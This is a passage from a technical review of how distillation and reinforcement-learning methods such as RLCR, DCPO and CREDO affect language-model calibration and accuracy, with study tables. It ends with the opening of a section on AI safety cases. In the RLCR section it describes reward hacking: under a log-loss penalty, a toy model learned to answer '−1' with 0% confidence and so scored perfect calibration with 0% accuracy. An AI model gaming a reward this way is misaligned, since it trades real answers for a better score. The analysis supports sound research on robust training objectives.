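In the earlier example, three answers are right 60%, 30% and 10% of the time. Suppose a calibrated teacher gives them exactly those probabilities. A student trained to match the teacher's full distribution does best by copying the probabilities, so it becomes calibrated too. A student trained only on the teacher's top answer always has the first answer as its target, so it learns to assign it a probability of 100%.

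Developers can also fine-tune the student on text that the teacher wrote, often including its reasoning. If they keep everything the teacher samples, the student sees the three answers in the right proportions. Keeping only the solutions with correct final answers changes those proportions. If the teacher tries each question once, 46% of its attempts are correct. Correct attempts that gave the first answer are 36% of all attempts, so that answer makes up 78% of the training data. If the teacher instead sampled until every question had a correct solution, the first answer's share would return to 60%.

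In on-policy distillation, the teacher grades the student's text by giving its own probabilities for each next token. The loss is often the reverse KL divergence, KL(student ‖ teacher), and the student still does best by matching the teacher. Some recent methods also show the teacher the right answer. Suppose the teacher then gives 98% to the right answer and 1% to each of the others. The student can't see the answer or tell the questions apart, so it has to settle on one distribution for all of them. Under reverse KL, the best choice is

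student(y) ∝ exp(average of ln teacher(y))

which puts 74% on the first answer. Forward KL, with the student and teacher swapped, would lead to the ordinary average of the teacher's probabilities, or 59%.

| Training signal | Student's confidence in the first answer |
|---|---|
| Teacher's full distribution | 60% |
| Teacher's top answer | 100% |
| Teacher's sampled answers, all kept | 60% |
| Teacher's sampled answers, one try each, only correct ones kept | 78% |
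| Teacher's grading of student text (reverse KL) | 60% |
| Grading by a teacher that sees the right answer (reverse KL) | 74% |

The first answer is right 60% of the time in every row. The figures assume that the student answers directly and learns its target perfectly.

### The full distribution or the top answer

*Distillation Scaling Laws* (Busbridge, Shidani et al., 2025) compared students pretrained on a teacher's full next-token distribution over web text with students pretrained on only the teacher's top token. The teachers were base models of several sizes with ECEs between 0.4% and 0.6%, and the students had 198M parameters.

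Students trained on the teacher's full distribution were well calibrated against the actual next tokens, while students trained on the teacher's top token were overconfident. When the researchers scored predictions against the teacher's top token instead, the top-token students were calibrated and the full-distribution students were underconfident. Each student had learned to predict the target it was trained on. The teacher's top token is easier to predict than the actual next token because it is always the same in a given context, even when the teacher assigns it a probability of only 40%.

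The top-choice students' ECE on real text was high but fell as the teacher got larger, probably because a larger teacher's top choice is more often the actual next token. Busbridge and colleagues also compared these students' confidence with the teacher's. With small teachers, the students were more confident than the teacher. With larger teachers, the students were only slightly more confident than the teacher where their confidence was high, and less confident than the teacher where they were unsure.

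When the researchers increased training from about 4 billion tokens to 128 billion, ECE on real text fell for the full-distribution students and rose for the top-choice students. More training brought each student closer to its target, and only the full-distribution target was calibrated.

The calibration results don't include accuracy, so they can't show whether the top-choice students picked the right token more or less often. Elsewhere in the paper, cutting the teacher's distribution down to its most likely tokens raised students' log loss unless they also trained on the actual text. But log loss penalizes overconfidence as well as wrong choices.

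### Overconfident teachers

Copying the teacher's full distribution preserves calibration only if the teacher is calibrated. In *Task-Specific Knowledge Distillation via Intermediate Probes*, Brown and Russell (2026) used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a post-trained model, as the teacher and DeBERTa, a text classifier with 86M parameters, as the student. The task was AQuA-RAT, a set of algebra word problems with five answer options.

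One student model was trained on the teacher's answer probabilities and another on the output of a probe. The probe had been trained on labelled questions to predict the answer from the teacher's activations.

| Model | Mean confidence | Accuracy | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 74.5% | 44.7% | 30 |
| Student of the teacher | 48% | 26.6% | 21 |
| Probe | 52% | 50.3% | 2 |
| Student of the probe | 35.5% | 29.4% | 6 |

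The student that learned from the teacher's probabilities was much more overconfident than the student that learned from the probe's. Both students also learned from the correct answers, with the same weight, so the difference comes from the teacher's probabilities or the probe's. Brown and Russell don't report the confidence of a student trained on correct answers alone, so the experiment doesn't show how overconfident such a small classifier would have been without the teacher or the probe. They also report mean confidence rather than ECE, and only for this test.

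The effect on accuracy is less clear. The probe was both more accurate and better calibrated than the teacher, so either difference could have helped its student. With chance at 20%, a student trained only on the correct answers scored 29.3%, almost the same as the probe's student.

Image classifiers provide a cleaner test of whether the teacher's calibration affects the student's accuracy. Kim, Park and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Teacher Calibration in Knowledge Distillation*, applied temperature scaling to the teacher only, which changes its confidence but not its answers. These are two of their pairs on CIFAR-100, a dataset of small pictures in 100 classes, with ECE in percentage points:

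| Teacher and student | Teacher scaled? | Teacher's ECE | Student's ECE | Student's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet32x4, ShuffleNetV1 | No | 9.3 | 16.9 | 72.7% |
| | Yes | 2.9 | 8.7 | 73.7% |
| WRN-40-2, WRN-16-2 | No | 11.2 | 11.1 | 75.3% |
| | Yes | 3.0 | 3.6 | 75.9% |

The better-calibrated teachers produced students that were more accurate and better calibrated. Most of the other pairs also gained accuracy. Across 17 unscaled teachers, the teacher's calibration error predicted the student's accuracy better than the teacher's accuracy did (R² of about 0.9, compared with 0.56 and 0.68 for the two students tested). The 17 teachers also differed in architecture, so the scaling experiment is better evidence.

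The result should carry over best to language models that choose among fixed options, as in Brown and Russell's experiment, where the student matches one set of probabilities per question. The method is less likely to help when the teacher is a base model, which is often already calibrated, or when the student learns from written text. In that last case, raising the temperature of every token would make the teacher's reasoning more erratic and wouldn't directly correct a confidence that the teacher states as a number.

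Distillation does not always make a student as well calibrated as its teacher. As an example, Huang (2026) shows reliability diagrams for a large teacher and a small student in *Foundations of Reliable Inference*.

### Teachers that see the answer

Some on-policy methods use one model as both student and teacher and give the teacher extra information. *The Illusion of Certainty* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) tested two such methods on Qwen3-8B and OLMo-3-7B-Instruct. In self-distillation fine-tuning (SDFT), the teacher's prompt includes a reference solution. In self-distillation policy optimization (SDPO), the prompt includes one of the student's attempts that a checker found correct. The models answered chemistry questions or chose how to call software tools, and then stated their confidence.

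| Model and task | Mean confidence: start | SDFT | SDPO | Confidence minus accuracy: start | SDFT | SDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, chemistry | 89.7% | 97.2% | 93.5% | 58.7 | 48.1 | 12.9 |
| Qwen3-8B, tools | 97.1% | 99.6% | 97.3% | 32.4 | 32.0 | 31.1 |
| OLMo-3-7B, chemistry | 83.1% | 88.2% | 94.9% | 49.3 | 43.0 | 31.9 |
| OLMo-3-7B, tools | 91.1% | 98.1% | 98.5% | 36.7 | 30.5 | 30.5 |

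In Zhang and colleagues' results, the gap between confidence and accuracy narrowed after distillation in all eight cases, although they write that distillation made overconfidence worse. Mean confidence always rose, but accuracy rose more. ECE and the Brier score also improved in every case. (Two of the ECEs for SDPO are smaller than the gap in this table, which is impossible if both describe the same answers.) GRPO, which has no teacher, left the models with ECEs similar to SDPO's, so this much overconfidence doesn't require a teacher that sees the answer.

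In one test on a new task, calibration got slightly worse although accuracy improved. After SDFT on tool use, Qwen3-8B's accuracy on chemistry questions rose from 31.0% before any training to 36.7%, and its ECE rose from 0.587 to 0.599.

Zhang and colleagues measured discrimination as how often a right answer had strictly higher confidence than a wrong one, so a tie counts as zero instead of the half it gets in AUROC. Discrimination fell after SDFT for Qwen3-8B on tool use and for OLMo on chemistry, and rose in the other six comparisons. The Qwen3-8B score fell from 0.396 to 0.085, presumably because nearly every answer now had the same confidence.

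According to the paper's theory, confidence should rise because a teacher that sees a solution is more certain than the student has reason to be and succeeds more often than the student would alone. Both points are reasonable, but they don't determine what the student learns. In the three-answer example, reverse KL with such a teacher produced overconfidence and forward KL didn't. Comparing the two losses would be a good experiment, especially since Busbridge and colleagues found that forward KL consistently gave better students in pretraining.

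In the SDFT prompts, the reference solution ended with a stated confidence of 1.0, which the teacher could copy. Some of the rise in the student's stated confidence may come from that line and not from the teacher having the right answer. A teacher that has the right answer could instead give low confidence to wrong answers in the student's text, which would train the student to tell right answers from wrong ones.

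The remedy Zhang and colleagues propose, calibration-aware on-policy distillation (CaOPD), also tests this explanation. It replaces the stated confidence, both in the teacher's prompt and in the student's text, with the share of the student's own attempts that were correct. Adding this change to SDFT lowered Qwen3-8B's mean confidence on tool use from 99.6% to 69.9% and slightly raised its accuracy, to 70.6%. The number in the training text therefore strongly affected the student's stated confidence. Mean confidence was within one percentage point of accuracy, but ECE was still 0.228 because the model was overconfident on some answers and underconfident on others.

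### SFT, reinforcement learning and on-policy distillation

In *Post-Training Shifts Confidence*, Li, Du and colleagues (2026) compared three training methods, starting from the same model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and using the same pool of mathematics problems. For supervised fine-tuning (SFT), a 32B reasoning model wrote solutions, and the researchers kept only those with correct final answers. For on-policy distillation, the student wrote its own solutions and was trained to match the token probabilities of the same 32B model, which was not shown the answer. For reinforcement learning (RL), they used GRPO with a reward for correct answers. The SFT model was therefore also distilled, and only the RL model had no teacher.

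The confidence signal came from the k most likely next tokens at each point:

confidence = −(1/k) × Σ ln p(token)

The confidence score is high when one token dominates, because the other tokens then have very low probabilities. With k = 2, an even split scores 0.69 and a split of 99% to 1% scores 2.31. The score isn't a probability, so it can't be compared with accuracy to compute ECE. The study instead tests whether confidence ranks problems or solutions usefully.

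Li and colleagues tested the models on two years of the AIME math contest, the 2023 AMC contest and MATH500, a set of 500 problems. Before the model wrote anything, they used its confidence in the first token to predict whether the majority answer among its attempts would be right. After the reasoning, they ranked the attempts at each problem by average confidence and took a majority vote among only the top 10%. The table gives averages over the four tests.

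| Model | AUROC before reasoning | Accuracy, vote of all attempts | Accuracy, vote of the most confident 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.594 | 46.2% | 46.4% |
| SFT | 0.526 | 59.8% | 54.4% |
| RL | 0.320 | 57.4% | 62.8% |
| On-policy distillation | 0.644 | 58.5% | 53.5% |

The model trained with on-policy distillation gave the most useful confidence before reasoning, and the RL model gave the most useful confidence afterwards. Before reasoning, the RL model's confidence had an AUROC of 0.320, well below chance, so the model tended to be more confident on the problems it went on to fail. Li and colleagues describe this early confidence as unreliable, but reversing its ranking would give an AUROC of 0.680, higher than on-policy distillation's. A user would need some problems with known answers to discover that the ranking should be reversed, and the reversal might not hold on other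 problems.

Filtering raised the RL model's average accuracy by 5.4 points and lowered that of the SFT and on-policy distillation models by about 5 points each. Half of this average comes from two AIME tests with only 30 problems each, but the pattern is the same on MATH500, where filtering raised RL's accuracy from 83.2% to 86.7% and lowered SFT's from 85.2% to 83.0% and on-policy distillation's from 89.0% to 85.8%. The losses are harder to interpret than the gain, because voting over only a tenth of the attempts may lower accuracy even when that tenth is chosen at random, and Li and colleagues don't report a random tenth for comparison.

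Li and colleagues also tested confidence during reasoning by stopping any attempt whose recent confidence fell below a threshold and leaving it out of the vote. When this cut token use to 30%, accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 18.8% to 26.9% for SFT, from 20.8% to 26.5% for on-policy distillation and from 21.6% to 22.9% for RL. They conclude that SFT gives the best signal for early stopping. On MATH500, though, on-policy distillation gained more than SFT (6.6 points against 4.6).

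Which method made the model "better calibrated" therefore depends on how the confidence is used. Deciding which problems to send to a stronger model requires confidence that ranks problems before any reasoning, while choosing among finished solutions requires confidence that ranks attempts at the same problem. A model can do one well and the other badly. This also helps reconcile the RL result with Ma and colleagues' finding that GRPO lowered AUROC in mathematics, since their AUROC compared answers to different problems, while the filtering here compares attempts at one problem.

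### Confidence at different points in the reasoning

To see why the methods differed, Li and colleagues tracked average confidence through correct and incorrect solutions to AIME 2024 problems. In the SFT model, correct solutions had higher confidence most of the way through. In the RL model, correct and incorrect solutions had almost the same confidence at first and separated once the model had committed to an approach. In the on-policy model, correct solutions had higher confidence early on, but incorrect ones overtook them later.

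Li and colleagues don't test what causes this reversal. It may happen because the teacher grades the student's text even after the student has made a mistake. If the teacher confidently predicts how a wrong solution will continue, the student learns to be confident there too. The SFT model wouldn't learn this as directly, because its training solutions all ended in correct answers.

The researchers then used confidence only from the part of each solution where it had looked reliable (the last 40% for the SFT and RL models, the first 60% for the on-policy distillation model). For RL, a vote of the most confident 5% of attempts reached 63.5% accuracy, 6.1 points above a vote of all attempts. For on-policy distillation, a vote of the most confident 10% improved from 53.5% to 55.0%, still below the 58.5% from a vote of all attempts, so the late reversal seems to explain only part of the loss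 from filtering.

Restricting early stopping to the first 60% of each solution also helped the on-policy model on all four tests, by 0.9 to 3.3 points at the 30% budget. But this rule requires the solution's final length, which isn't available until the model finishes writing. A working system would have to estimate it, which could make the gains smaller.

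## Trials of training methods meant to keep both accuracy and calibration

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) introduced RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards) in *Beyond Binary Rewards*. It is the most discussed test of whether a method can protect calibration during training without lowering accuracy.

### A reward with a Brier penalty

In RLCR, the model gives an answer and then states its confidence q. With y equal to 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, the reward is

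reward = y − (q − y)²

A right answer with full confidence earns 1. A wrong answer earns 0 if the model stated 0% and −1 if it stated 100%.

An obvious worry is that the model could give answers it knows to be wrong, state 0% confidence and be perfectly calibrated. Damani and colleagues prove that this doesn't pay. If an answer has probability p of being right, its expected reward is

p − p(1 − q)² − (1 − p)q² = p² − (q − p)²

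For any answer, the best confidence is q = p, which makes the last term zero. The reward is then p², which rises with p, so the best answer is the one most likely to be right.

The same argument fails for log loss. If the penalty is logarithmic and the model states its confidence honestly, the expected reward is

p + p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p)

This expected reward is 0 at p = 0 and 1 at p = 1, but it is negative for every p between 0 and about 0.65. A model whose best answer is 60% likely to be right would therefore earn more by deliberately giving a wrong answer and stating 0% confidence. The logarithmic penalty has no upper limit, so no fixed reward for correctness can always outweigh it. A bounded rule like the Brier score works, but only if correctness has enough weight. If a right answer earned half a point instead of one, the expected reward would be p² − p/2, and deliberate errors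 would earn more whenever the best answer was less than 50% likely to be right.

Damani and colleagues tested this with a toy task in which the model was given up to five draws from an unknown distribution over five options and had to predict the next draw. With the Brier penalty, it was right 34.4% of the time, with an ECE of 0.02. With the log penalty, it learned to answer "−1", which is not one of the options, with 0% confidence. Its accuracy was therefore 0%, but its ECE and Brier score were also 0, the best possible score on both.

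The log penalty did not cause this collapse on real questions. On HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from two paragraphs, accuracy was 59.5% and ECE was 0.07. The toy prompt had told the model it could answer "−1" with 0% confidence when unsure, which probably made the exploit much easier to find.

### RLCR's results

For the main experiment, Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 HotpotQA questions. For two thirds of the questions, they removed one or both of the paragraphs needed to answer, so the model often had good reason to be unsure. They used GRPO without dividing by the group's standard deviation, the step that had caused overconfidence in Bereket and Leskovec's experiments. They then tested the model on HotpotQA and six other question sets covering trivia, mathematics, science and common sense.

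| Method | HotpotQA: accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Other tests: accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| RLVR | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| RLVR plus a classifier | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 53.9% | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

On HotpotQA, the training task, RLCR was 0.9 points less accurate than RLVR, and its expected calibration error (ECE) was less than a tenth of RLVR's. On the other tests, RLCR was no less accurate, and its ECE was less than half of RLVR's.

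RLVR's ECEs are those of a model that always reports full confidence, equal to 1 minus its accuracy on both HotpotQA (1 − 0.630) and the other tests (1 − 0.539). Its AUROC is at chance. RLVR looked well calibrated on CommonsenseQA only because every method was right about 90% of the time there, which gives even an always-certain model a low ECE.

The starting model here was a true base model, unlike those of Ma and colleagues and Yaldiz and colleagues. On the six other tests, RLVR barely changed the model's accuracy but raised its ECE from 0.40 to 0.46, so training made its stated confidence less calibrated. That confidence was already poorly calibrated before training, which doesn't conflict with the finding that base models are calibrated when researchers measure confidence by agreement among samples.

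A simple correction could have achieved much of RLCR's improvement on HotpotQA. Replacing RLVR's constant 100% confidence with 63%, its average accuracy, would bring its ECE close to zero and lower its Brier score from 0.37 to about 0.23 (0.63 × 0.37), compared with 0.21 for RLCR. But the correction can't provide RLCR's AUROC of 0.69, or a sensible confidence on a new task where the model's average accuracy is unknown.

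The classifier in the table is a second 7B model that Damani and colleagues trained to predict whether RLVR's answers were right. It nearly matched RLCR on HotpotQA but not on the other tests, and using it requires running two large models.

RLCR models also write an analysis of their uncertainty before stating a confidence, but the reward matters more. When the researchers told the RLCR model to skip the analysis, its ECE on HotpotQA rose only to 0.09 and its accuracy was 61.7%. Asking the RLVR model to write an analysis lowered its ECE only from 0.37 to 0.34.

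The results held up reasonably well with other models and data. With OLMo-2-7B-Instruct, accuracy on HotpotQA was 61.3% after RLCR and 61.7% after RLVR, with ECEs of 0.09 and 0.38. With Qwen3-8B, the two methods were again within a point of each other in accuracy, but the gap in ECE was smaller, at 0.23 for RLCR and 0.36 for RLVR. After training on mathematics, Qwen2.5-7B scored 72.7% with RLCR and 72.9% with RLVR, with ECEs of 0.10 and 0.26. On tests outside mathematics, RLCR's accuracy was 1.6 points lower than RLVR's, and its ECE was 0.25 against 0.49.

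In one variant, the researchers fine-tuned the model on 500 written uncertainty analyses before the mathematics training. This gave the best calibration, but accuracy outside mathematics fell to 43.8%. The model often found the right answer in its reasoning and then wrote an unrelated number in the answer field. Adding a warning about this to the prompt raised accuracy to 49.8%, so most of the apparent trade-off between accuracy and calibration came from this formatting error.

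### Separate rewards for the answer and the confidence

DCPO (decoupled calibration policy optimization), which Ma and colleagues proposed in March 2026, gives the two parts of a response different rewards. The tokens of the reasoning and answer get the usual reward for correctness. The tokens of the stated confidence get

confidence reward = −|q − target|

where the target is halfway between this response's correctness (0 or 1) and the share of correct responses in its group. Each reward affects only its own tokens, so a badly chosen confidence can't make the model less likely to repeat a good solution. Ma and colleagues designed the method around their claim that the gradients for accuracy and calibration conflict, but separating the rewards could help even if that claim is wrong.

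They trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics with each method and averaged the results over five tests:

| Method | Accuracy | ECE of stated confidence |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO, asked for its confidence | 57.4% | 0.372 |
| RLCR | 56.5% | 0.139 |
| DCPO | 60.8% | 0.128 |

RLCR was 4.3 points less accurate than DCPO. It was also 3.9 points less accurate than GRPO, which scored 60.4% when it answered without stating a confidence, but the gap was only 0.9 points when both models had to state one. Part of RLCR's apparent loss of accuracy therefore comes from having to state a confidence, and DCPO seems to have avoided that loss.

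The best evidence for decoupling is a version of DCPO without it. Accuracy fell from 60.8% to 57.3%, and ECE doubled to 0.258.

DCPO's confidence reward uses absolute error, but Ma and colleagues' proof that the method leads to correct confidence assumes a strictly proper scoring rule, which absolute error is not. Suppose the model solves a question in 70% of its attempts and can't tell which attempts succeeded. The target is then 0.85 for the right answers and 0.35 for the wrong ones. Squared error would be lowest at the average target, 0.70, but absolute error is lowest at the median, 0.85. The model would therefore learn to be overconfident on questions it usually gets right and underconfident on those it usually gets wrong.

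The bias may not have done much harm in practice. It should be greatest when the target is only the response's own correctness, because the best confidence is then always 0% or 100%. Yet the version with that target had an ECE of 0.138, close to DCPO's, perhaps because the model could often distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones.

### Does RLCR cost accuracy?

Two other groups have since rerun both methods on Qwen3-8B. Wang, Luo and colleagues found no loss of accuracy with RLCR, but Fan and colleagues, who averaged over three training runs, found a loss.

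| Study and task | Accuracy: RLVR | RLCR | DCPO | ECE: RLVR | RLCR | DCPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Damani and colleagues, HotpotQA | 63.0% | 62.1% | – | 0.37 | 0.03 | – |
| Damani and colleagues, mathematics | 72.9% | 72.7% | – | 0.26 | 0.10 | – |
| Ma and colleagues, mathematics | 57.4% | 56.5% | 60.8% | 0.37 | 0.14 | 0.13 |
| Wang, Luo and colleagues, mathematics | 64.2% | 65.3% | 64.7% | 0.32 | 0.14 | 0.12 |
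| Fan and colleagues, mathematics | 70.6% | 68.2% | 72.2% | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.22 |
| Fan and colleagues, code | 58.1% | 55.3% | 57.6% | 0.18 | 0.08 | 0.15 |

RLCR had a lower ECE than RLVR in all six comparisons, and its accuracy ranged from 2.8 points lower to 1.1 points higher. DCPO was more accurate than RLCR in three of the four comparisons that include both, but it was less well calibrated in Fan and colleagues' runs.

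These losses don't contradict Damani and colleagues' theorem. The theorem describes the best possible policy, but a training run of a hundred or so steps stops well before reaching it. What matters on the way is how strongly the reward favors right answers. Under RLVR, a right answer earns 1 more than a wrong one. Under RLCR, with the same stated confidence q, it earns

[1 − (1 − q)²] − [−q²] = 2q

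more. At 100% confidence that is 2 points, but at 10% it is only 0.2. A model that has learned to state low confidence on hard problems therefore gets little extra reward for solving one. Dividing by the group's standard deviation would restore the scale if every response in a group stated the same confidence. If the confidences differ, some of the variation in reward has nothing to do with whether the answers are right.

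This would explain why the losses tend to be larger on harder tests. In Ma and colleagues' results, RLCR and DCPO both scored 90.2% on MATH-500, but on AIME24 RLCR scored 32.8% and DCPO 41.6%. MATH-500 was hard for Llama 3.1 8B, which scored 28.8% on it with RLCR and 36.5% with DCPO. In Fan and colleagues' runs, RLCR trailed GRPO by 0.7 points on MATH-500, 4.6 on AIME 2024 and 6.9 on AIME 2025, but by only 1.0 on AIME 2026. This mechanism remains a hypothesis, because the AIME tests have just 30 problems each and none of the studies tested it directly.

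The setups also differed in ways that could have affected the results. Damani and colleagues used easier mathematics tests and sampled 32 responses per question, while the other groups sampled eight. Ma and colleagues limited responses to 3,000 tokens, which is tight for competition problems. Wang, Luo and colleagues allowed 8,192 tokens and trained only on groups that contained both right and wrong answers. RLCR can only reward lower confidence in a group with no right answers, so excluding such groups may have protected accuracy. Fan and colleagues also allowed 8,192 tokens in mathematics and still found lower accuracy, so the length limit can't fully explain the different results.

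### Training the token that carries the confidence

Yaldiz and colleagues found that the final answer letter after a chain of reasoning almost always has a probability near 100%. They remove this token from the GRPO objective and train it with log loss instead. The target is 100% on the chosen option if the answer is right, and an even spread over all the options if it is wrong. Pushing the chosen option below an even share could make the model write a letter that its reasoning doesn't support.

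The trial covered three sizes of Qwen3 on four datasets. ECE was lower than with GRPO in all 12 cases, by 4.8 points on average. The difference in accuracy ranged from −2.7 to +2.5 points and averaged +0.3. On the two datasets not used in training, accuracy was 1.1 points higher than with GRPO and ECE was 4.9 points lower.

However, ECE can't reach zero with these targets. If there are K options and the answer is right with probability p, log loss is lowest when confidence is p + (1 − p)/K. With two options and 88% accuracy, that makes the model overconfident by 6 points on average. On the two-label moderation test used in training, the method left ECEs of 7 to 9 points, so the choice of target may account for most of the remaining error. Giving the other options a larger share after a wrong answer would reduce this bias but make the mismatch between reasoning and letter more likely.

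Fan and colleagues' method, CREDO, doesn't use a stated number. They add two tokens to the vocabulary, one for high confidence and one for low, and place them after the answer. The model's confidence is

c = P(high) / (P(high) + P(low))

CREDO trains the predicted confidence, c, directly with squared error, toward the same halfway target as DCPO. The researchers can therefore calculate exactly how each model weight should change to improve c, whereas a confidence the model states as a number can be trained only by rewarding whichever number it sampled. CREDO also puts more emphasis in training on answers whose outcome was far from c.

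Over three runs, CREDO's accuracy in mathematics was 75.2%, against 70.6% for GRPO, and its ECE was 0.10 against 0.20. AUROC rose from 0.78 to 0.93. In code, accuracy was 60.0% against 58.1%, and ECE was 0.06 against 0.18. The calibration gain held when the researchers tested mathematics models on code and code models on mathematics, and accuracy was within one percentage point of GRPO's in both cases.

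The calibration gain is more convincing than the accuracy gain. When Fan and colleagues varied the weight of the calibration loss, ECE in mathematics stayed between 0.09 and 0.12 at every positive weight. Accuracy was 75.3% at the chosen weight of 0.03, but 71.5% at 0.01 and 70.8% at 0.05. These alternative weights had only one run each, but a real benefit should not depend so sharply on the exact weight.

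Another control bears more directly on whether there is a trade-off. A model learned to answer through ordinary GRPO, while a separate output learned to predict whether each answer was right, without affecting the reward. In a single run, accuracy in mathematics was 70.2%, compared with 71.7% for plain GRPO, and ECE was 0.106, compared with 0.174. AUROC was 0.90. Most of the calibration gain was therefore available without changing how the model learned to answer.

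### Preparing the model before reinforcement learning

CalibSFT, from Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), addresses the shortage of low confidences at the start of training. The researchers sampled 50 responses to each question from the starting model and replaced each stated confidence with a target halfway between the response's correctness and the question's success rate. They selected equal numbers of responses for each of 100 target values and fine-tuned the model on them. Training used the confidence from every selected response but the reasoning only from correct ones, so that the model could learn to state low confidence in wrong answers without learning to produce them.

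On its own, CalibSFT cut ECE in mathematics from 0.34 to 0.14 and lowered accuracy by 0.8 points. The larger benefit came from adding reinforcement learning afterwards:

| Method | Mathematics: accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Other tests: accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLCR | 65.3% | 0.145 | 0.824 | 44.0% | 0.312 | 0.694 |
| CalibSFT, then RLCR | 67.2% | 0.086 | 0.863 | 45.7% | 0.182 | 0.713 |
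| DCPO | 64.7% | 0.122 | 0.782 | 44.0% | 0.324 | 0.681 |
| CalibSFT, then DCPO | 64.8% | 0.104 | 0.851 | 44.8% | 0.173 | 0.728 |

CalibSFT improved ECE, AUROC and average accuracy for all five reinforcement learning methods the researchers tried. It also added a training stage and about 1.8 million sampled responses, so some of the accuracy gain may come from the extra training on correct solutions.

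### Remedies for preference training

Leng and colleagues showed that reward models give higher scores to replies that state high confidence, even when those replies are worse, and proposed two corrections. One trains the reward model on replies with confidence scores attached, so that high confidence raises the score of the better reply and lowers the score of the worse one. The other keeps the reward model but adjusts its scores during PPO, so that stating high confidence raises the reward for replies that score above the running average and lowers it for those that score below. They report that both methods reduced calibration error and performed comparably to ordinary PPO. Both rely on the reward model to score better replies higher, which is a weaker signal than checking replies against the right answer.

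Xiao and colleagues' simpler remedy, SFT on labelled multiple-choice questions, can restore calibration without lowering accuracy as long as the model stays below their accuracy threshold. Further fine-tuning can push a model past the threshold, and for this case they add a penalty on calibration error to the training loss. Past the threshold, the developer has to give up some accuracy or accept some miscalibration. The threshold's location is unknown, so it is hard to say how often developers would face this choice.

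### Repairs after training

Temperature scaling is the cheapest repair. If a model's logits for the answer options are z₁, z₂ and so on, the corrected probability of option i is

exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Developers choose the temperature that gives the lowest log loss on questions with known answers. The most probable option stays the same at any temperature, so accuracy doesn't change.

With two options, temperature scaling also keeps questions in the same order of confidence, so AUROC stays the same. With more options, the order can change. Suppose two questions have five options each. The model gives 60% to one option and 40% to another on the first question, and 62% to one option and 9.5% to each of the others on the second. At T = 2, the top probabilities become 55% and 39%, so the model becomes more confident on the first question. Such changes are a side effect, since T is the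 same for every question and carries no information about which answers are right.

One temperature also can't suit every test, because a model that is slightly overconfident on easy questions and badly overconfident on hard ones needs a different T for each. Temperature scaling doesn't apply directly to stated confidence. A developer can instead map each stated number to the accuracy observed at that number, but if the model always states 100%, every answer gets the same corrected confidence.

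Some confidence signals rank answers well and need only rescaling. On HotpotQA, the average token probability of the RLVR model's answers had an AUROC of 0.72, higher than RLCR's 0.69, but its ECE was 0.36. Damani and colleagues didn't try rescaling it. Rescaling would probably have worked well on HotpotQA but less well on the other six tests, where the AUROC was only 0.60.

Without labelled questions, a post-trained model can be calibrated against its base model. *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* chooses the temperature that brings the post-trained model's confidence closest to the base model's, using only questions on which the two models give the same answer. Where they disagree, the base model's confidence underestimates how often the post-trained model is right, so including those questions would make the temperature too high. *Calibration without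 Ground Truth* likewise corrects a stronger model by comparing it with a weaker but better-calibrated one. These methods fail where the base model is itself miscalibrated, as it may be on questions about common misconceptions.

Merging changes the model itself. Hu and colleagues averaged the weights of a base model and its post-trained version in different proportions. Some mixtures were more accurate than either original and recovered much of the calibration lost in post-training. Because a merged model can give different answers, merging can change both accuracy and the ranking of confidences, so the developer has to retest everything post-training was meant to achieve.

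A developer can also improve the ranking just by reading the stated number differently. Fan and colleagues replaced the digit the model wrote with the average of all the digits it might have written, weighted by their probabilities. For GRPO in mathematics, this raised AUROC from 0.78 to 0.86 but lowered ECE only from 0.199 to 0.192. Temperature scaling corrects the scale of the confidences but mostly leaves their order unchanged. The training methods and the separate classifiers can change both scale and order.

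### The methods side by side

The table covers the methods whose figures are directly comparable. Changes are in percentage points, and a negative change in ECE is an improvement. The last column gives the changes in accuracy and ECE on tests unlike the training data.

| Method and comparison | Accuracy | ECE | Tested off-distribution? |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLCR against RLVR, HotpotQA (Damani and colleagues) | −0.9 | −34 | Yes: +2.3, −25 |
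| RLCR against RLVR, mathematics (Damani and colleagues) | −0.2 | −16 | Yes: −1.6, −24 |
| RLCR against GRPO, mathematics (Fan and colleagues) | −2.4 | −4 | Yes, on code: +0.7, −9 |
| DCPO against GRPO asked for its confidence, mathematics (Ma and colleagues) | +3.4 | −24 | In a rerun by Wang, Luo and colleagues: +0.1, −19 |
| Decision-token loss against GRPO (Yaldiz and colleagues) | −0.5 | −5 | Yes: +1.1, −5 |
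| CREDO against GRPO, mathematics (Fan and colleagues) | +4.6 | −10 | Yes, on code: +0.9, −18 |
| CalibSFT then RLCR, against RLCR alone, mathematics (Wang, Luo and colleagues) | +1.9 | −6 | Yes: +1.8, −13 |
| Separate classifier on RLVR, HotpotQA (Damani and colleagues) | 0 | −30 | Yes: 0, −22 |

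## Arguments over calibration in safety cases

In a safety case, a developer sets out the reasons and evidence for believing that a system is safe enough to use in a particular way. Companies in nuclear power, aviation and rail already write safety cases, usually ahead of a major decision such as whether to start operating a system. Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, sketch what one might look like for an advanced AI model. It has four parts:

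| Part | What it covers | Example from the sketch |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | What "safe enough" means | Less than a one in ten million chance per year of causing an event that kills 1,000 or more people |
| Argument | Claims that together imply the system meets the objective | The model isn't capable enough to cause serious harm, even if it tries |
| Evidence | Test results and reviews, with an account of how they were produced | Capability tests and a report by outside testers |
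| Scope | The system and conditions the argument applies to | Anyone with a free account can use the model, and an AI monitor flags suspected misuse to staff |

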